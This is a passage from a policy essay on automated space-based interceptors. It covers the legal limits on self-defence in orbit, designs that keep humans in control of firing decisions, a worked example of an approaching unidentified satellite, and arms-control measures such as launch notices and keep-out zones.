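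The Outer Space Treaty applies the United Nations Charter to space, and the Charter permits force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments believe this includes an attack that is about to happen. Either way, the response must be necessary and proportionate. Entering a keep-out zone is not an armed attack, and it is not illegal in itself because the treaty bars countries from owning any part of space. A platform programmed to shoot at anything that entered would therefore break the law in many ordinary cases.

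A mistaken shot would be hard to defend legally. In its 2003 ruling on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s, the International Court of Justice held that the test of necessity is objective and leaves no room for the attacking government's discretion. A government could not meet that test merely by showing that its computer had classified a satellite as hostile, though some lawyers think an honest and reasonable mistake should count as an excuse.

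Under the Outer Space Treaty, governments are responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, and automating a weapon does not transfer that responsibility to the machine or its manufacturer. Compensation is less certain. The Liability Convention of 1972 requires a country to pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was at fault, but to pay for damage to another country's satellite only if it was at fault. The owner of a destroyed satellite might struggle to prove fault if a machine-learning system had fired for reasons its operators could not explain.

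### The Geneva decision, China and Russia

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to start drafting international rules. The United States and Russia have resisted making such rules legally binding.

Even binding rules might not cover weapons in orbit. The Geneva talks have been about "lethal" autonomous weapons, and a government could argue that a device that destroys only missiles and uncrewed satellites is not lethal.

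China has also left itself room to allow automatic firing in orbit. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The features it listed include lethality, no human control at any stage, and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. An interceptor that its owner could switch off would not fit this description, even if it selected all its own targets. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not cover conventional weapons in orbit.

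In 2008, and again in 2014, Russia and China formally proposed a treaty that would ban all weapons from orbit, which would make the question of who may fire them irrelevant. American officials objected that the draft had no inspection system and allowed countries to keep anti-satellite rockets on the ground. China's test in October 2026 has weakened the proposal further, because a satellite that fires a projectile at a missile appears to be the sort of weapon the draft would prohibit.

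## Can people keep control while machines provide the speed?

People can keep some control over a weapon without approving each shot. They can decide earlier, when they arm it or set its limits, or they can keep the ability to stop it after the computer has chosen a target. These designs save different amounts of time, and none prevents every kind of mistake.

### Designs between full approval and full automation

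In the simplest compromise, a person arms the system in a crisis and the computer fires. The interceptors stay locked in peacetime, so a misread satellite launch cannot cause a shot then. Once an officer unlocks them, they can fire without waiting for a human decision. But they would still be locked when a surprise attack began, and any mistaken shot would come during a crisis, when it is most likely to start a war.

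The Soviet Dead Hand system, which Klare describes in *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (2020), divided the work the other way round, with the machine raising the alarm and officers deciding whether to fire. An interceptor with 25 seconds to spare may not be able to wait for a person to make that decision.

With a veto window, the computer announces its target and fires after a fixed delay unless somebody objects. A ten-second delay would shorten a boost-phase interceptor's reach by 40 kilometres, compared with 120 for a 30-second decision. Against a Hwasong-18, the defender would need roughly a quarter more interceptors than if they fired immediately. The window can stop a mistake that a person recognises immediately, such as a shot at a rocket known to be carrying astronauts. It fails if the supervisor is distracted or an enemy jams the link. Designers must then choose whether the weapon fires when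 it receives no reply, which lets an enemy remove human control by jamming, or holds fire, which lets the same jamming disable it.

Limits on automatic fire cost almost no time, because the computer can check them itself. They restrict how much damage a mistake can do:

- A limit on place confines fire to a zone around the platform. Brian Chow, a policy analyst formerly at RAND, would build this limit into the hardware. Chow (2020), in *Space Traffic Management in the New Space Age*, proposes "bodyguard" spacecraft with short-range weapons such as robotic arms, which could hardly threaten anything outside the zone.
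- A limit on altitude could forbid interceptors to hit anything above, say, 250 kilometres. That would protect nearly all satellites already in orbit, but not a rocket carrying a new one, and some missiles would still be burning when they passed the limit.
- A limit on the number of targets stops a runaway exchange, but an attacker can send one more weapon than the limit allows.
- A limit on time makes the permission lapse after a few hours. An attacker can wait for that, and officers may start renewing the permission out of habit.

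Requiring two independent sensors to detect the same target before firing protects against targets that do not exist, like the missiles reported in November 1979. But the system must wait for the slower sensor, which usually rules out radar confirmation in the boost phase. An enemy can also block a shot by blinding one of the sensors. Even when both sensors detect an object in the same place, their data may not show why it is there.

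The computer could also try something harmless first. When a satellite enters the zone, Chow would have the zone's owner announce the intrusion and demand that the satellite leave. If it stayed, the bodyguard would jam or dazzle it, release decoys, or tow it away. As a last resort, the bodyguard would bend the intruder's antennas or solar panels, which disables a satellite with little debris. A mistake early in this sequence does little harm, but the steps take time, and an attacker who is being dazzled may decide to fire at once.

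Finally, the computer could defend the platform automatically while people approved everything else. In the strictest version, it may fire only at a weapon already flying towards the platform. A person must approve any shot at the satellite that launched the weapon, or at a missile heading for Earth. In the earlier example, this keeps the computer's 43-second advantage over a person, and it largely prevents an exchange of counterattacks. It does not help against a space mine, which gives no warning, and it does not speed up missile defence. But it would fit section 224, which requires a human decision for boost-phase defence but probably does not cover self-defence.

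### An unidentified satellite approaches

Suppose that, during a crisis, an unidentified satellite fires its engine 250 kilometres from an armed platform in low orbit. Brian Weeden, then at the Secure World Foundation, explained in a debate with Chow that one satellite takes about one orbit to manoeuvre around another. That is 90 to 100 minutes in low orbit and 24 hours in geostationary orbit (Chow and Weeden, 2020, *Securing Our Military Satellites against Shadowing Spacecraft*).

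In this example, a satellite approaches the platform for 100 minutes at a steady 2.5 kilometres a minute. By minute 20, trackers have predicted the close pass. The satellite enters a declared 50-kilometre zone at minute 80 and is ten kilometres from the platform at minute 96.

Until minute 96, the platform's sensors may record the same approach whether the satellite is attacking or has a fault. If it is attacking, it then launches an interceptor, which arrives 14 seconds later. If it has a fault, a stuck thruster has pushed it off course, its owner has lost contact, and it will drift harmlessly past.

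| Design | If it is an attack | If it is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every shot | The platform survives only if the person orders fire before minute 96 | The satellite is safe if the person waits |
| A person armed the system earlier; the computer fires at anything entering the zone | The platform probably survives | The computer destroys a harmless satellite |
| The same rule, with a ten-minute veto window | The platform probably survives, unless somebody objects | The computer destroys the satellite unless somebody objects by minute 90 |
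| The same rule, limited to this zone, one target and six hours | The platform probably survives, if this is the only attacker | The computer destroys one harmless satellite, then stops |
| The same rule, if two sensors agree | The platform probably survives | The computer destroys the satellite, because both sensors correctly report its approach |
| The platform moves away at minute 20 | The attacker has to follow, and so reveals its intent, or shoot from further away | The satellite keeps to its old path, and nobody fires |
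| The computer fires only at an incoming weapon | The platform gets one shot and has a 0.6 chance of surviving | Nobody fires |

Of the designs here, only moving early produces new evidence about intent. If the platform changes its speed by five metres a second at minute 20, by minute 100 it will be about 90 kilometres from where it would have been. The same burn at minute 80 would move it only about six kilometres by then. After the earlier burn, a platform carrying interceptors would reach each point on its orbit about 12 seconds early or late, which would hardly affect its work. Following the platform is not conclusive evidence of hostile intent, since a repair craft with faulty software might also follow. Chow warns that an attacker with more fuel can keep following however often its target moves.

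Jamming would be a worse first response in this case because it could block the commands the owner was using to try to regain control of the satellite.

A combination of designs works best. The platform moves early, people spend the next hour trying to reach the satellite's owner, and a person decides whether to attack the satellite. The computer may fire only at a weapon that has been launched. If that person wrongly decides to wait, the platform still has some chance of surviving.

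This plan depends on the approach happening during the crisis. Chow's main fear is that China could move satellites close to American ones in peacetime, which is legal, and leave them there until the Americans were used to them. People would then have no approach to study once the crisis began. If an interceptor were launched from ten kilometres away, the platform would have only nine seconds to fire a shot that could still stop it.

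Weeden thought the threat was exaggerated. Docking was extremely difficult even for a repair craft that docked with a cooperating satellite in February 2020, and he expected an attacker to get better results from jamming or from weapons that destroy satellites outright. Chow agreed about a war already under way, but not about its opening moments. Weeden's point about docking also applies less to a satellite that can shoot, as a Chinese satellite apparently did in October 2026, because it does not need to touch its target.

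### Who moves the setting?

General Guetlein's plan for adjustable automation would let operators switch between such designs as an attack grew. Gopalaswamy and Dant agree that no chain of command could approve thousands of separate shots in time, but they object that Guetlein described a slider without settling who would control it. Someone has to decide whether the threat has grown and which shots the system may then take without human approval.

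They also warn that an adversary may learn what moves the slider. Suppose the system becomes fully automatic after detecting more than ten launches in a minute. An enemy could fire 11 cheap rockets to trigger the change, then send up something harmless for the system to destroy. Or it could launch no more than ten real missiles a minute and keep the defence in its slower setting. A human commander would be less predictable, but might move the slider too late, or too early out of fear.

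Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to write and rehearse the rules long before it needs them, as nuclear commanders have done through doctrine and law. They oppose letting one contractor own the decision software, because a single failure could then disable the whole defence and the company would gain leverage over the government.

Written rules would settle who has authority, but an enemy could learn them more easily than it could learn one officer's judgment, because hundreds of people would rehearse them and the enemy may be able to observe the exercises. The government could limit the damage by making automation harder to increase than to reduce. Only a named commander could increase it, the increase would lapse after a few hours, and either a duty officer or the computer could reverse it. An enemy could then still slow the defence down, but could not make it fire automatically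 just by imitating an attack.

### From a siren to a shot

Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend as a model the automatic sirens of Israel's Home Front Command, which had the advantage of being tested against thousands of real launches.

Part of the model carries over to orbit. Officials can decide in calm conditions what evidence they need and who is responsible, and can practise until everyone knows their part. But the amount of evidence needed should be very different. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *M* the cost of failing to act on a real threat, and *F* the cost of acting on a false one. If acting fully prevents the harm, it makes sense when

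*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose an unnecessary siren does 1 unit of harm and a missed warning does 1,000. The siren should sound if the chance of an attack is above about 0.1 per cent. If wrongly destroying another country's spacecraft does 500 units of harm and losing the platform does 10, the computer should fire to save the platform only if it is at least 98 per cent sure of an attack. If the target is a city whose loss would do 10,000 units of harm, about 5 per cent would be enough. But if a mistaken shot could start a nuclear war, raising its expected harm to 10,000, that threshold would rise to 50 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why a rule that works well for sirens could be reckless for self-defence.

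Israel's experience also does not transfer well to orbit. Israel could compare its rules with what happened after each of those thousands of launches, and it could learn from false alarms too. No country has comparable experience of attacks in orbit, and gaining it from a false shot there would be very damaging. Rehearsals can teach officers their roles and test the rules on harmless launches, but they cannot show how well the rules would work against a real enemy.

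### Is a few seconds enough for control?

A person with five seconds to object has real control over some decisions. For example, an officer who learned an hour ago that a crewed launch was due can recognise the rocket and stop the shot. Without any such information about a rocket, the officer can do little except accept the computer's answer about whether it is hostile or reject that answer blindly. Rejecting it is not obviously safer, since doing so may let a missile through.

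The number of alerts matters as much as the time allowed for each. An attendee at the Pentagon's 2025 industry day told Defense One that the defence might face hundreds of missiles from Russia or China. If 300 alerts came in one minute and two people split them, each person would have 0.4 seconds per alert. They could still stop the entire engagement but could not usefully supervise individual shots.

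Drills could measure how much control a crew has. Testers would mix false alarms with simulated attacks and count how often the crew stopped the weapon from firing in each case. If the crew stopped none of the shots in 50 false alarms, it would provide someone to hold responsible but no protection against mistaken firing. If it stopped most of those shots but also half the shots against simulated attacks, the government would have to decide whether the added safety was worth the lost protection. The drills would also need to test for automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily, by sometimes having the computer give a wrong answer with high confidence.

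When events move too fast for a crew, whoever wrote the rules has most of the control. *Decisions without deciders*, the article in The Space Review, argues that at machine speed "governance is whatever was specified before the crisis". The article is mainly about software that allocates satellite services, but its recommendations are equally useful for weapons. It calls for a named authority who can override the system and must answer for its decisions, with the legal basis settled in advance. Writing the rules beforehand gives people real control over the situations they foresaw, but in other situations they have only chosen what the machine will do when nobody understands what is happening.

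### Agreements between states

Governments can also make harmless behaviour easier to recognise. In *Space Assurance or Space Dominance?* (2003), Krepon and Clary proposed rules for space modelled on Cold War agreements. Those agreements discouraged dangerous manoeuvres and simulated attacks at sea, as well as the use of lasers that could injure the other side's forces.

Launch notices would give the computer evidence before a rocket left the ground. Krepon and Clary wanted notices to include the launch site, direction, payload and expected orbit, which a computer could compare with the rocket's actual path. An announced launch should still arouse some suspicion, since an attacker could file a false notice. But the defence would have good reason to wait while a rocket followed its announced course, unless it turned towards a city.

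Declared keep-out zones would give a satellite's owner more time to react and a clearer sign that an approach was deliberate. Weeden doubted that they would be much of a barrier in geostationary orbit, where the same small engine burn can carry a satellite across 50, 100 or 500 kilometres. He thought zones could still help provide warning and help a country write its own rules for using force. Chow replied that his 50-kilometre zone was meant for robotic spacecraft and that other threats needed other defences. Both arguments are consistent with the earlier figures. A satellite drifting in at 2.5 kilometres a minute takes 20 minutes to cross such a zone, but an interceptor takes 32 seconds.

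A limit on close approaches could also apply to the number of satellites approached. Chow's *Space Arms Control* proposes prohibiting any country from placing its spacecraft too close to more than a set number of another country's satellites at once, and allowing pre-emptive self-defence against a violation. Chow's *Avoiding Space War Needs a New Approach* (2015) sets the number high enough that nobody would exceed it by accident, and low enough that losing that many satellites would do no serious damage. This works well when a single satellite strays because of a stuck thruster, since that would not justify a shot. It is less suitable for missile-warning satellites, because a country may have only a few and could not safely lose any.

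These rules would also make a violation stronger evidence of hostile intent. Suppose 100 harmless satellites and one attacker would otherwise enter a zone. If an agreement keeps out 99 of the harmless ones, the chance that an intruder is hostile rises from about 1 per cent to 50 per cent. But an automatic weapon that fired at every intruder would still be firing at a harmless satellite half the time.

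A hotline could help officers tell the two cases apart. In the worked example, they have an hour between the first prediction and the satellite's entry into the zone. They could ask its owner whether it was under control and, if so, request a specific manoeuvre that trackers could check. A call would be useless once the interceptor was on its way, and the other side also has to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

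Krepon and Clary acknowledge the objection that such rules may break easily in a crisis, and they expect combatants to ignore any ban on jamming. The rules are more useful against accidents, because countries that want to avoid a war have reason to follow them. Klare recommends that the United States, Russia and China hold talks about the dangers of automating nuclear command, and these could reasonably include weapons in orbit.

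Countries could do some of this without a treaty. In a SpaceNews article, Chow proposed that the United States declare its own limits, follow them in its own dealings with potential adversaries, and announce any change at least a year ahead. Other countries would then know which approaches the United States considered threatening, but not how an American platform might respond to one.
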